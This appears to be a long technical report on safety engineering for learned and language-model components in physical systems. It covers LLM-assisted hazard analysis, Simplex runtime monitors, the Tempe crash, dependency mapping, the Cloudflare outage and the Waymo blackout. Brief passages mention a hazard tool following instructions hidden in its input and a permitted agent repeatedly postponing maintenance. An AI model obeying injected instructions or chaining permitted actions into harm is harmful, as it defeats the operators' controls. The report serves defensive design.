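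The researchers tested five models on an emergency brake, a medical infusion pump and a drone's landing system. GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system, and Claude Sonnet 4 listed an average of 183. No human experts analysed the same systems for comparison, so the longer lists may contain more real hazards, more repetition or both. The models are also older than the best ones available in late 2026.

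The measured agreement between two lists also depends on the matching method. The tool matched entries by shared words, and a second program matched them by meaning. For losses, hazards, unsafe control actions and constraints, word matching gave agreement rates 43 to 61 percentage points lower than matching by meaning. An operator who used word matching to estimate missing hazards from the overlap between two models would therefore greatly overestimate how many were missing.

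#### Analysing the analysing tool

Tetteh and colleagues also applied STPA to the tool itself, since a bad hazard analysis can lead engineers to build something dangerous. The unsafe control actions they found include releasing a report with unresolved errors, changing the model without recording the change, and following instructions hidden in a system description. They turned these findings into eight rules for running the tool, such as keeping a log of every call to a model and blocking the release of a report that fails its checks.

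When two strong models analysed the tool's own description, their combined text mentioned all eight rules. A weaker pair covered three. The strong pair also covered all eight for a separate code-review tool. However, the scoring program searched for certain words and phrases, and its results agreed only moderately with those of a language model that judged the same texts. The program can detect that an analysis mentions a logging problem, but not whether the analysis shows an understanding of it.

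Another set of 21 rules covers how the model should write an analysis, for example by not inventing safety standards and by making every constraint testable. On 20 requests designed to provoke mistakes, these rules raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2 under the researchers' own scoring rules. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest raised it only to 1.05.

Tetteh and colleagues report that one of their earlier results did not hold up. An exploratory run had suggested that the analyses covered more of the tool's own hazards when the model received a fuller set of rules. When the researchers repeated the test with fixed settings, the model covered six of the eight topics with no rules and three with the full set. Further repeats showed that much of the difference was random variation, which is a good reason to run such an analysis several times before relying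 on it.

The water works would probably do best to have an engineer draw the control structure and a language model fill in the combinations. The engineer would then check the contexts against the plant's flow records. If the model comes from the same family as models B and C, it may share their blind spots, so a second analyst who has not seen its list would be a better check than running the model again.

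## Conventional controllers that limit learned ones

A hazard analysis can show that a high setpoint is dangerous before the flow falls, but something still has to keep model C's approval from taking effect. Runtime assurance does this with a monitor that watches an untrusted controller and a simpler, trusted controller that takes over when the system nears the edge of a safe region. Engineers need to prove only the monitor and the trusted controller correct, which is much easier than verifying a neural network.

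### The Simplex architecture

The best-known form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, which began as a way to try out new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, describe its three parts:

- The high-performance controller usually does the job well but comes with no guarantee. It may be a neural network.
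- The safe controller is simple and conventional. It may do no more than stop the machine.
- The safety monitor applies a switching rule to decide which of the two is in charge.

One test system is a pole that a motor must keep balanced on the end of a rotating arm. The monitor combines the angles and speeds into one index, which is 0 when the pole is balanced and 1 at the edge of the region from which the safe controller can recover. A neural network balances the pole until the index reaches 1. The safe controller then takes over and hands back control only when the index has fallen below 0.1. Without the gap between these thresholds, control could keep switching back and forth at the edge of the region.

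### The safe region

The region of attraction is the set of states from which the trusted controller will bring the system back to its target. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* that this region is not necessarily safe, because a robot can hit something while returning to its path. The safe region contains only the states from which the trusted controller can recover without passing through a forbidden state.

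The monitor predicts where the system will be at the end of the next control period if it carries out the untrusted command, and switches controllers if that state lies outside the safe region. Nesti and colleagues left this prediction out of their pendulum controller because computing time was short and their estimate of the safe region was cautious. The omission caused no trouble in their experiments, but they advise other designers to include the prediction.

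At the water works, the state has to include the water in the pipe. On the quiet night, the outlet reading was still normal when the first overdosed water entered the pipe, but the system had already left the safe region because no adjustment of the pump could remove the chlorine. If the plant had an outlet valve that the trusted controller could shut, the safe region would be larger, because the controller would have another twelve and a half minutes to hold the water back.

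Without such a valve, the monitor has to compare the pump's rate with the flow. Suppose the pump adds 200 milligrams a second while the flow falls by 1 litre a second every second. The newly dosed water reaches 4 mg/L when the flow has fallen to 50 litres a second. If measuring the flow and changing the pump's rate takes one second, the monitor has to switch at 51 litres a second. If that takes ten seconds, the monitor has to switch at 60 litres a second, when the water contains only 3.3 mg/L.

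### Safety filters

A safety filter leaves the untrusted controller running and changes its commands only as much as necessary. Suppose the pump is about to add 200 milligrams a second at a flow of 40 litres a second, and the operator has set a limit of 3.5 mg/L for newly dosed water. A filter would lower the rate to 140 milligrams a second, while a switch to a trusted controller that aims for 1.0 mg/L would lower it to 40. The filter stays closer to the untrusted controller's original command but leaves the water closer to the limit.

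Many filters use a control barrier function, a function whose value is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. In every control period, an optimisation program looks for the command closest to the requested one that does not let this value fall too fast. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) lists the difficulties with this method. Engineers may struggle to find a valid barrier function, and the program may run out of time or find no acceptable command. Near the edge, the filter can also turn on and off rapidly, which wears out the machinery.

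A third arrangement blends the two controllers' commands, giving the trusted one more weight as danger increases. The transition is smooth, but the blended command may be worse than either original. If one controller steers left around a post and the other steers right, averaging their commands can send the vehicle straight into the post.

### Stopping in time

Suppose a robot moves at 2 metres a second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared. The distance it needs to stop is

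speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking).

The second term is 2² ÷ 4 = 1 metre, however quickly the robot decides. The table adds the distance the robot covers before the brakes act, and shows what happens if the obstacle is 2 metres away when a sensor first detects it.

| Delay | Distance needed | Obstacle at 2 metres |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 1.4 m | stops with 0.6 m to spare |
| 0.5 s | 2.0 m | stops just in time |
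| 0.8 s | 2.6 m | hits it at about 1.5 m/s |

A chain of models can easily take 0.8 seconds. A vision model might take 0.1 seconds, a language model that plans the route 0.5, and a second model that reviews the plan 0.2. The robot still hits the obstacle, even though no single model is slow and every answer may be right. To avoid the obstacle with this delay, it would have to travel at no more than about 1.6 metres a second.

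The designer could instead give the monitor its own distance sensor and a direct connection to the brakes. If that path takes 0.1 seconds, the robot needs only 1.2 metres to stop, however long the language models take. This advantage disappears if the monitor has to wait for the obstacle's position from the chain.

The calculation has to use the longest delay, because an obstacle may appear when the delay is longest. On Nesti and colleagues' pendulum, the round trip through the neural network took from 0.3 to almost 4.0 milliseconds, and a new command was due every 4 milliseconds. Delays through a remote server can vary much more. CISA warns that AI may not meet the strict timing requirements of industrial control, especially when it takes an active part in the control loop.

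### Tests on robots

Jäger and colleagues tested their 2026 design on a wheeled delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its planned path, because a pavement is about 2 metres wide. The design has two trusted controllers. The slower one can recover from more states, and the faster one gets the robot back to its path sooner. Calculating one controller's safe region took about 100 minutes on a laptop, but engineers do this in advance. While the robot is driving, the monitor only selects the parts of the region that apply to the bends ahead. This took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 milliseconds at worst, and the control period is 50 milliseconds.

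The researchers first simulated the robot with the same equations they had used to calculate the region. They reversed the untrusted controller's steering for three seconds in each of 4,000 runs. Looking one control period ahead was enough, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres. They then repeated the test on circular paths, first in a more realistic simulator with wheel slip and noisy sensors and then on the real robot.

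| How far ahead the monitor looked | Largest deviation, realistic simulator | Largest deviation, real robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s (one period) | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

The simple equations leave out wheel slip and the time a real robot takes to change direction, so the monitor has to switch earlier than they suggest. Only the longest prediction, 0.75 seconds, kept the real robot within its limit in every arrangement. This is good evidence that the design can work, but the researchers found that value by trial, so the proof no longer covers the robot. With this setting, the trusted controllers intervened 70 times without a violation. Like the 70 faultless runs in the chemical study, this supports at best a failure rate below about 4 per cent, and safety-critical systems normally need a far lower one.

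In a final test, a neural network trained to imitate a human driver steered the robot around an urban track. The monitor looked 0.6 seconds ahead. In three runs, the trusted controllers intervened three times, for about a second or less each time, and the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of its path. These figures exclude interventions at the start and end of the route.

In Nesti and colleagues' second system, a neural network drove a rover along a corridor. The safe controller worked more like a filter. As the rover neared a wall or an obstacle, the controller capped its speed at 1.5 metres a second, then at 1, and finally stopped it until a person allowed it to continue. When somebody threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within its 0.1-second cycle.

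The researchers also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands. The speed caps took effect and the rover finished the course. However, the researchers had kept the safety distances at the sides small to avoid false stops in a narrow corridor, and had justified them partly by the network's normal top speed of 1 metre a second. The attack invalidated that justification, and one successful run is not enough to show that the distances are safe. A safe region should be defined without assuming that the controller it guards against works normally.

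### What the guarantee assumes

The first assumption is that the monitor's estimate of the system's state is correct. Jäger and colleagues' monitor uses a series of points along the path to estimate how sharply it bends. Using many points smooths out noise but can hide a sharp bend, while using only a few points leads to false alarms. On the rover, a single laser scanner supplies data to both the network and the monitor, so one fault could cause errors in both, as with the shared sensor at the water works.

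The model of the physical process must also be correct, or wrong only in ways that make the monitor more cautious. The delivery robot met neither condition until the researchers lengthened the prediction. Nesti and colleagues checked their pendulum's region by varying the model's parameters by 5 per cent and testing states along its edge. They found no state from which the safe controller could not recover, but they acknowledge that sampling cannot give an absolute guarantee.

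Finally, the trusted controller has to remain available and have a safe action to take. At the water works, stopping the dosing pump prevents an overdose, but if nobody restarts it, untreated water reaches the outlet twelve and a half minutes later at the night flow. A driverless taxi that stops whenever the situation is unclear may block a road. In such cases the trusted controller has to keep the process going in a simpler way, such as by dosing at 1.0 mg/L in proportion to the measured flow.

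### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo to which Uber had added its own automated driving system, and an employee was in the driver's seat. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives the details.

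The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 107 metres away and travelling at 44 mph, but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | changes between vehicle and unknown | changes between stationary and along the lane |
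| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path |

The sensors had recorded her moving steadily across the road. But whenever the classification changed, the software treated her as a new object and ignored her earlier positions. As a result, she repeatedly appeared to the software to be standing still or travelling along the next lane.

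The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before any hard braking, so that it could check the danger and the employee could take over. The company was worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The car gave no warning when the delay began. When the delay ended, the system calculated that its permitted braking could not prevent the collision, and in that case its design ruled out hard braking just to reduce the impact. It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at about 39 mph.

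Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the emergency began, and it travelled about 19 of those metres during the one-second delay. Removing the delay alone would have achieved little, because another rule let braking increase by only 5 metres per second squared each second. By a rough calculation, the car would still have hit at 35 mph if it had braked immediately under that rule. Uber later raised the limit from 5 to 20, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph.

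The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other. The brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands.

Volvo simulated the crash with its emergency braking switched on and varied the woman's movement in 20 ways. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the system's pedestrian function worked only up to 43 mph, close to the car's actual speed. In a British research centre's closed-track test with a dummy pushing a bicycle, the standard car also either avoided the collision or slowed down considerably.

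#### The learned part and the connections

The object classifier is the part of such a system that engineers normally train. Of the causes in the table, only the changing classification clearly belongs to that part.

| Cause | Where it arose | Change after the crash |
|---|---|---|
| The classification kept changing | perception | newer software recognised a pedestrian 4.5 s before impact, in simulation |
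| Each new classification erased the object's history | link from perception to path prediction | the system keeps earlier positions |
| No rule expected people to cross away from a crosswalk | path prediction | crossing is now a possible goal |
| Hard braking waited for one second | link from planning to the brakes | no delay |
| No hard braking if a collision was unavoidable | link from planning to the brakes | the system brakes to reduce the impact |
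| Volvo's emergency braking was off | link between two control systems | it stays on, with separate radar frequencies and a priority rule |

Designers have to expect that a classifier will sometimes be unsure about a person with a bicycle at night. Even with the same unstable classifications, a program that kept the earlier positions might well have predicted her path. In Uber's simulation, its newer software braked more than four seconds before the impact, but the simulation combined several of these changes, so it does not show how much each contributed. Volvo's simulation is more informative on this point because it changed only one thing.

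The car had most of the parts of a Simplex architecture, but its designers had turned off the simple braking system and relied on an employee instead. The NTSB named the employee's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The employee had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, while a phone streamed a television programme. The NTSB also listed Uber's inadequate safety culture, the woman's crossing while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. Uber had previously put two employees in each car, and did so again afterwards.

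### What the agencies ask of plant operators

CISA's joint guidance of December 2025 similarly advises that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in industrial plants. It says operators should limit active control by AI without a person in the loop. They should also ensure that every process that uses AI can return to conventional automation or manual control, and set thresholds for that return in advance, such as a minimum level of performance. The NSA (2025), one of the agencies behind the guidance, summarised part of it as using AI only where its benefits clearly outweigh the risks.

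At the water works, the operator could therefore keep model C as a reviewer but should not count its approval as a safety measure. An operator following the guidance might practise running the plant without any of the models, return to a setpoint of 1.0 mg/L whenever model A's forecasts have been badly wrong for several days, and have a person confirm each new setpoint. The guidance, which is voluntary, also recommends listing every AI component and everything that relies on it, and testing each model on separate equipment before it reaches the plant.

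The weakest part is the reliance on people. The guidance warns that staff may lose their skills and miss what the AI misses, and that when AI acts directly on the process, problems can escalate before anyone notices. A person has several minutes to judge a dosing plan, but the employee in Tempe had one second after the system recognised the emergency, and no signal when that second began. When time is that short, only an automatic safeguard can help.

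#### Functional safety standards

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on control equipment working correctly, and industry has detailed standards for it. CISA notes that international AI standards were written mainly for office computing, and that AI systems may not meet industrial safety certification requirements.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, sorts AI technology into three classes by how far existing functional safety standards can cover it. The standards can cover the first class, and additional methods can make up for what they lack in the second. No known methods are sufficient for the third. The report gives guidance but sets no requirements, so ISO and IEC began work on a specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, that would set them. A Simplex design avoids part of the problem because engineers can certify the monitor and the trusted controller under existing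 standards, provided that the safety case does not rely on the learned part.

### Can a chain that writes text or code have a safe region?

Defining a safe region requires a measurable state, a way to predict the next state, and a trusted action that restores a good one. For example, a robot that is allowed to stray 1 metre from its path and is 0.4 metres away has 0.6 metres of margin left. There is no comparable measure of how close a dosing plan written in plain language is to being dangerous. Designers still have three common ways to limit what a chain's output can do.

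**Schema checks.** A schema lists the fields a message must contain and the values each may take. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues argue that a good interface needs much more than a format. It should also specify each message's units, uncertainty and source, the period for which it applies, and the conditions under which it holds. They also say a component should be able to answer "unknown" instead of guessing. The paper is a research agenda and does not test these proposals.

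The conditions could have prevented the overdose on the quiet night. When the controller accepts 2.0 mg/L at a flow of 100 litres a second, a conventional program can calculate that the pump's rate is safe only while the flow stays at or above 50 litres a second. If the flow approaches that limit, the controller returns to 1.0 mg/L and sets the pump to match the measured flow. This gives the setpoint a safe region, but only because the program has a model of how chlorine mixes with water. It could not calculate a safe region for written advice telling the operator to postpone a repair.

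**Permission limits.** The operator can let model C send a setpoint but deny it access to the trip's settings. This works even if model C misinterprets all of its input. But model C can still take any harmful action that its permissions allow. Permissions also apply to each action separately, and a series of permitted actions may cause harm. If an agent may postpone a maintenance job by a week, it can postpone the same job every week for a year.

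**Reversible actions** come closest to the idea of recovery. A coding agent can work on a copy of the controller's program, where deleting the copy undoes any mistake. Any change the agent makes to the copy is therefore within the safe region, but loading the new program into the controller is outside it. Mistakes also have to be noticed before anyone can undo them. A persuasive but wrong report may go unnoticed for months, and deleting it does not reverse the decisions people based on it.

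| Control | What it stops at the water works | What gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Schema check | a missing unit, or a setpoint of 20 mg/L | a well-formed setpoint based on a wrong forecast |
| Permission limit | a change to the trip's limit | a harmful setpoint within the range |
| Reversible action | lasting damage from a faulty draft program | anything already in the water, or never noticed |

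Designers can also write rules about the task itself. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) describes a simulation in which a car received commands that were safe to drive but wrong for its trip, such as skipping a required stop, entering a restricted area or using up its fuel. An ordinary Simplex monitor detected none of these, and the car completed 44 per cent of its trips, the same as with no monitor. A second monitor predicted whether the car could still finish its trip under each command. Its detection rate was 59 per cent, and it raised the completion rate to 73 per cent.

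The test included only the three kinds of fault that the monitor was built to check, so the result is probably better than it would be for unexpected mistakes. For a chain that writes dosing plans, the operator could write similar rules about disinfection, chemical stocks and planned repairs. A plan could follow all of these rules and still be bad for a reason they don't cover.

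## Mapping what the components depend on

A backup, such as a trusted controller, a second supplier or a human reviewer, is useful only if it still works when the component it backs up has stopped. Both may fail together if they depend on the same thing, which is often several steps removed from either. To find these shared dependencies, an analyst draws a dependency graph, which has an arrow from each component to everything it needs to work, including suppliers, power and people.

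### Drawing the map for the water works

The analysis has five steps:

1. List the components, including backups and people with a task.
2. From each component, draw an arrow to everything it needs directly.
3. Find out what those things need in turn, and continue until the answers lie beyond anything the operator could change.
4. For each function and its backup, compare everything the two reach along the arrows. Anything that both reach is a shared node.
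5. Ask what happens if each shared node is lost, gives wrong results or receives more work than it can handle.

Suppose the water works' operator has added two safeguards. A person on duty confirms each new setpoint, and a second model provider serves as a backup when the first is down. If no plan arrives, the person on duty enters 1.0 mg/L by hand.

| Component | Direct needs |
|---|---|
| Model A | plant sensors, the works' server |
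| Models B and C | model A's forecast, provider 1, the internet line |
| Spare models for B and C | model A's forecast, provider 2, the internet line |
| Person on duty | the plan, the forecast, the control-room screen |
| Programmable controller | outlet chlorine sensor, mains power |
| Trip | its own chlorine sensor, mains power |

In step 3, the analyst discovers that the internet line and the control-room screen run through one network switch, and that both providers protect their services with the same web-security company. Step 4 then gives these pairs:

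| Function | Backup | Shared nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Provider 1 | provider 2 | internet line, web-security company |
| Setpoint from the models | setpoint entered by hand | network switch, person on duty |
| Model C's review | confirmation by a person | model A's forecast |
| Controller | trip | mains power |

The switch is the worst of these. If it fails on a hot evening with 2.0 mg/L in force, no new plan can arrive and the person on duty cannot enter 1.0 mg/L either. When the flow falls, only the trip can prevent an overdose.

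Sharing mains power is less dangerous than it looks, because the dosing pump needs it too and a power cut stops the dosing. If the operator buys a standby generator for the pump and the controller but forgets to connect the trip, dosing will continue through a power cut with no working trip to stop it, which makes an overdose more likely.

Step 5 needs all three questions because a node can cause different trouble in each case.

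| Shared node | Lost | Wrong | Overloaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web-security company | neither provider answers | it rejects the works' requests as an attack | plans arrive after the flow has fallen |
| Person on duty | nobody confirms or enters a setpoint | the person approves a harmful plan | a power cut sets off 40 alarms, and the setpoint has to wait |
| Model A's forecast | model B has to guess the demand | model C and the person both judge a bad plan to be good | not applicable |

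The analyst should also note on each arrow how long the component can run without the thing it needs. A battery that runs the switch for two hours covers a short power cut but not a long one. The arrows do not show whether a component needs both of two things or only one, so the analyst has to record that separately before copying a shared node into the fault tree as a common cause.

### Four kinds of dependency

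People drawing such a map tend to include the wires and pipes but forget other kinds of link. The four types that Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly distinguished in 2001 make a useful checklist for step 2.

| Type | What connects the two | Example at the water works |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | one uses a material or energy that the other produces | the pump needs electricity and deliveries of chlorine |
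| Cyber | one needs information that the other sends | the controller needs an approved setpoint |
| Geographic | one local event can damage both | the cables of the controller and the trip share a duct |
| Logical | a rule, a market or a human decision | a price rise leads the operator to move models B and C to the same cheaper model |

Two systems are interdependent when each needs the other. For example, a power station may get its cooling water from a water plant that it supplies with electricity. Besides common-cause failures, the same framework describes two ways that problems spread between systems. In a cascading failure, one system's failure causes another's. In an escalating failure, a disruption in one system worsens a separate disruption in another, as when blocked roads delay the crew repairing a power line.

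### Dependent failures in ISO 26262

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, makes a similar analysis part of the safety case. Its dependent failure analysis identifies failures that are not statistically independent and classifies them as cascading or common-cause. Two elements have freedom from interference if no cascading failure between them could violate a safety requirement. Independence is stricter because it also rules out common-cause failures.

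Suppose model A and a program that monitors the flow run on the same server. Model A interferes with the monitor whenever it takes so much processor time that the monitor misses its deadline. Reserving processor time for the monitor removes this interference, but the two are still not independent, because a broken power supply would stop both.

Freedom from interference is enough for running entertainment software on the same processor as safety software. But a designer needs independence to split one strict safety requirement between two redundant parts, each developed to a less strict level.

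For software, the standard focuses on timing, memory and the exchange of information, including lost, delayed, repeated or corrupted messages. Engineers have good defences against problems in all of these areas, such as checksums that detect when the network has altered a plan. But these defences don't stop a harmful plan that model B produced and the network delivered intact. For a chain of models, the analyst therefore also has to treat the content of each message as a way for one component to disturb another.

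### When two networks need each other

Interdependence can make a large system collapse suddenly. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues showed this in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2010), prompted partly by the Italian blackout of 2003, in which power stations and the communication network that controlled them disabled each other. Their model has two networks. Every node in one has a partner in the other, and neither partner works without the other. The failure then unfolds in rounds:

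1. A random share of the nodes in the first network fails, leaving a share p.
2. The partners of the failed nodes fail too.
3. In each network, any node that has lost its connection to the largest remaining cluster fails.
4. The partners of those nodes fail, and steps 3 and 4 repeat until nothing changes.

If the links are random and each node has k of them on average, the share P that survives satisfies

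P = p(1 − e^(−kP))².

The term e^(−kP) is the probability that none of a node's links leads to the surviving cluster. The square appears because a node needs a link to the surviving cluster in its own network and its partner needs one in the other. The formula for a single network has no square.

With k = 4, a single network keeps a large working cluster until 75 per cent of its nodes fail, but the paired networks collapse when about 39 per cent fail. Just before that point, 31 per cent of the nodes still work, and just after it almost none do, so the number of working nodes gives little warning of the collapse.

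Unlike in this model, the links in engineered systems are not random, and many nodes can work without a partner for a while, on a battery or under manual control. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin found in the same year that the collapse becomes gradual if enough nodes can work alone. The model also treats every connected node as working, but a connected power line can be overloaded. Korkali and colleagues compared the model with more detailed models of power and communication networks in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (2017). In most cases, more coupling made the system less vulnerable, because communication helped to control the cascade.

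The collapse threshold is not useful for a plant with a dozen components, because an analyst can check what happens when each one fails. But the model does give analysts a good reason to look for loops in the map, particularly loops that could prevent a restart. For example, if the network switch loads its settings from a server that it can reach only through that same switch, the plant will not restart after the switch is replaced or power is restored.

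### The Cloudflare outage

A dependency failure stopped a learned component on 18 November 2025 without any error by the model. Cloudflare is a company whose machines stand between many websites and their visitors. One of its services uses machine learning, among other methods, to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025) traces what went wrong:

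1. A change to a database's permissions caused a query to return duplicate rows.
2. The duplicates went into the feature file, which holds the detection rules and parameters. It grew from about 60 features to more than 200.
3. Machines across the network fetched the file, as they did every five minutes.
4. The proxies, conventional programs that handle the requests, had a fixed limit on the file's size. Their bot-management module failed, and they returned error messages to visitors.

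In Cloudflare's own account, quoted by Willison (2025), the file doubled in size, a smaller increase than ThousandEyes reports. Either way, the file exceeded the limit of 200 features.

Cloudflare has hundreds of locations, and if one is lost, others can take over. They could not back each other up here because they all received the same file. The failure was also hard to diagnose because a website might work at 11:35, fail at 11:40 and work again at 11:45, as some proxies loaded a good file and others crashed on a bad one. Engineers deployed a fix at 14:30, after stopping the automatic updates, installing an earlier file by hand and restarting the crashed proxies.

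The same bad file affected an older type of proxy differently. According to stas-in-ops (2025), an engineer's notes on Cloudflare's report, that proxy kept running but gave every request a bot score of 0. Low scores indicate bots on Cloudflare's scale, so a customer that blocked requests with low scores would have turned real visitors away. The newer proxies lost the scores, which stopped more websites but produced obvious errors.

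A map would have shown that every proxy depended on one file, but it would have included the limit on the file's size only if somebody had recorded it. Two common safeguards would have contained the damage even if nobody had thought of the limit. A proxy can keep its last working file if a new one fails to load, and operators can send each new file to a small share of the proxies first. If 1 per cent of the proxies test each file for five minutes, the rest receive new bot rules five minutes later, and a bad file disrupts only about 1 per cent of the traffic.

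Some customers had a backup and bypassed Cloudflare by sending visitors directly to their own servers. ThousandEyes saw the first of these changes at about 11:48, when Cloudflare acknowledged the problem. These customers lost Cloudflare's bot protection and, in some places, much of its speed. For X, latency from Tokyo rose from 1.2 to 112 milliseconds.

The outage also disrupted services of OpenAI and Anthropic. An operator using one as the backup for the other might have lost both, even though the two companies train their models separately.

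### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that they may proceed, and wait for the answer. The taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, but the requests for confirmation piled up, and cars stood in junctions and blocked streets.

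Waymo (2026) gives the company's timeline in a filing to the state's regulator. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's timeline.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first signals go dark, and the cars cross them without notable trouble |
| 14:20 | A Waymo car blocks traffic at the burning substation, and firefighters have to move it |
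| 15:00 | Waymo begins to recall cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| 17:00 | Requests for confirmation begin to far exceed their usual number |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
| 18:00 to 20:00 | The city receives the largest number of reports about stopped cars |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and were recorded as needing outside help. Some had other causes, such as heavy traffic. In more than 96 per cent of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a report on a city hearing, puts the number of stalled taxis at over 1,500, but that figure appears to count stops, not cars. The report also gives at least 63 cases in which somebody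 had to fetch the car.

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that experts at first suspected the cars had lost their mobile connection, and CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* repeated this explanation after the March hearing. Waymo instead describes a backlog of requests. A second radio link would help with a lost connection but not with a backlog. The backlog explanation is better supported, since Waymo saw the requests arriving and most cars eventually drove on. However, it does not explain the car at the substation, which was in the way hours before the surge.

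The failure was more in how the fleet was managed than in how the cars drove. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, called it an "operational management failure" in Fortune (2025). Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages.

The fallback for a stuck car was a telephone line for emergency services, and the blackout overwhelmed that too. City dispatchers called it 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. At the hearing, Waymo blamed the slow answers on the same surge of requests. In Rinaldi's terms this was an escalating failure, because the stopped cars added to the trouble the blackout was already causing. The emergency number received about 40 per cent more calls than on an average day.

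#### Why the queue grew

Suppose a taxi company has 400 driverless cars and eight remote agents. Each agent takes a minute to answer a request, so together they can answer eight a minute. On an ordinary day, each car asks for help about once every 100 minutes, for reasons unrelated to the other cars, so about four requests arrive each minute. Under the usual assumptions of queueing theory, a car waits less than a second on average for an agent. The company might well conclude that it has twice as many agents as it needs.

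Now a blackout darkens the signals across the city, and every car needs a confirmation after ten minutes of driving. At first, 40 requests arrive each minute. Waiting cars do not ask again, so the queue stops growing when requests and answers balance:

400 ÷ (10 + wait) = 8.

Each car drives for 10 minutes and then waits for 40, so 320 of the 400 cars are waiting at any moment.

| Remedy | Wait for an answer | Cars standing |
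|---|---|---|
| None | 40 minutes | 320 |
| Twice as many agents | 15 minutes | 240 |
| Cars ask half as often | 30 minutes | 240 |
| Both | 5 minutes | 80 |

Avoiding a long queue would take about 40 agents, who would be idle 90 per cent of the time on ordinary days. The original calculation was wrong because it treated the requests as independent. Spare capacity that easily covers random variation in requests is far too small when one event makes every car send a request.

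Suspending the service does not clear the streets at once either. Even if no car makes another request, eight agents need 40 minutes to answer the 320 already waiting. A similar backlog may be one reason so many reports reached San Francisco after Waymo had stopped taking passengers.

Waymo actually had somewhat more agents per car than in this example. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported about 70 agents on duty worldwide for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send requests less often.

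The law professor Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggests also managing the cars as one system. Some taxis were blocking others, so the order in which agents answered could matter as much as their speed. In the example, if one confirmation that a signal is dark could serve five cars at the same junction, eight agents could keep up with 40 requests a minute. Each car would still have to check separately whether the road was clear, and one mistaken confirmation would mislead five cars.

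#### What regulators have done since

Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for federal rules requiring backup remote operations, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). San Francisco asked California to require emergency plans that scale with a company's fleet size.

On 28 April 2026, California adopted rules that require companies to answer emergency services within 30 seconds and to direct their cars to leave an area within two minutes of an official order (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The DMV can also limit a company's fleet size when public safety requires it. The 30-second rule addresses a real failure, since one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on Waymo's line during the blackout.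 But a company can answer promptly and still have a long queue of waiting cars, and the announcement does not mention spare capacity for a surge of requests.

The California Public Utilities Commission, the state's other regulator, approved an expansion of Waymo's service on 14 August. Its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records that staff asked Waymo how it protects riders during disruptions and accepted the answer. San Diego's transit agency, citing the blackout, had objected that stopped cars could block its trolley tracks. Staff ruled the objection outside their authority because the vehicle department oversees road safety. The commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), proposed on 4 September, covers exemptions, permits and airports but not the blackout. Neither document contains a finding on why the cars stopped, so the explanation still rests largely on Waymo's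 own account.

### Available but wrong

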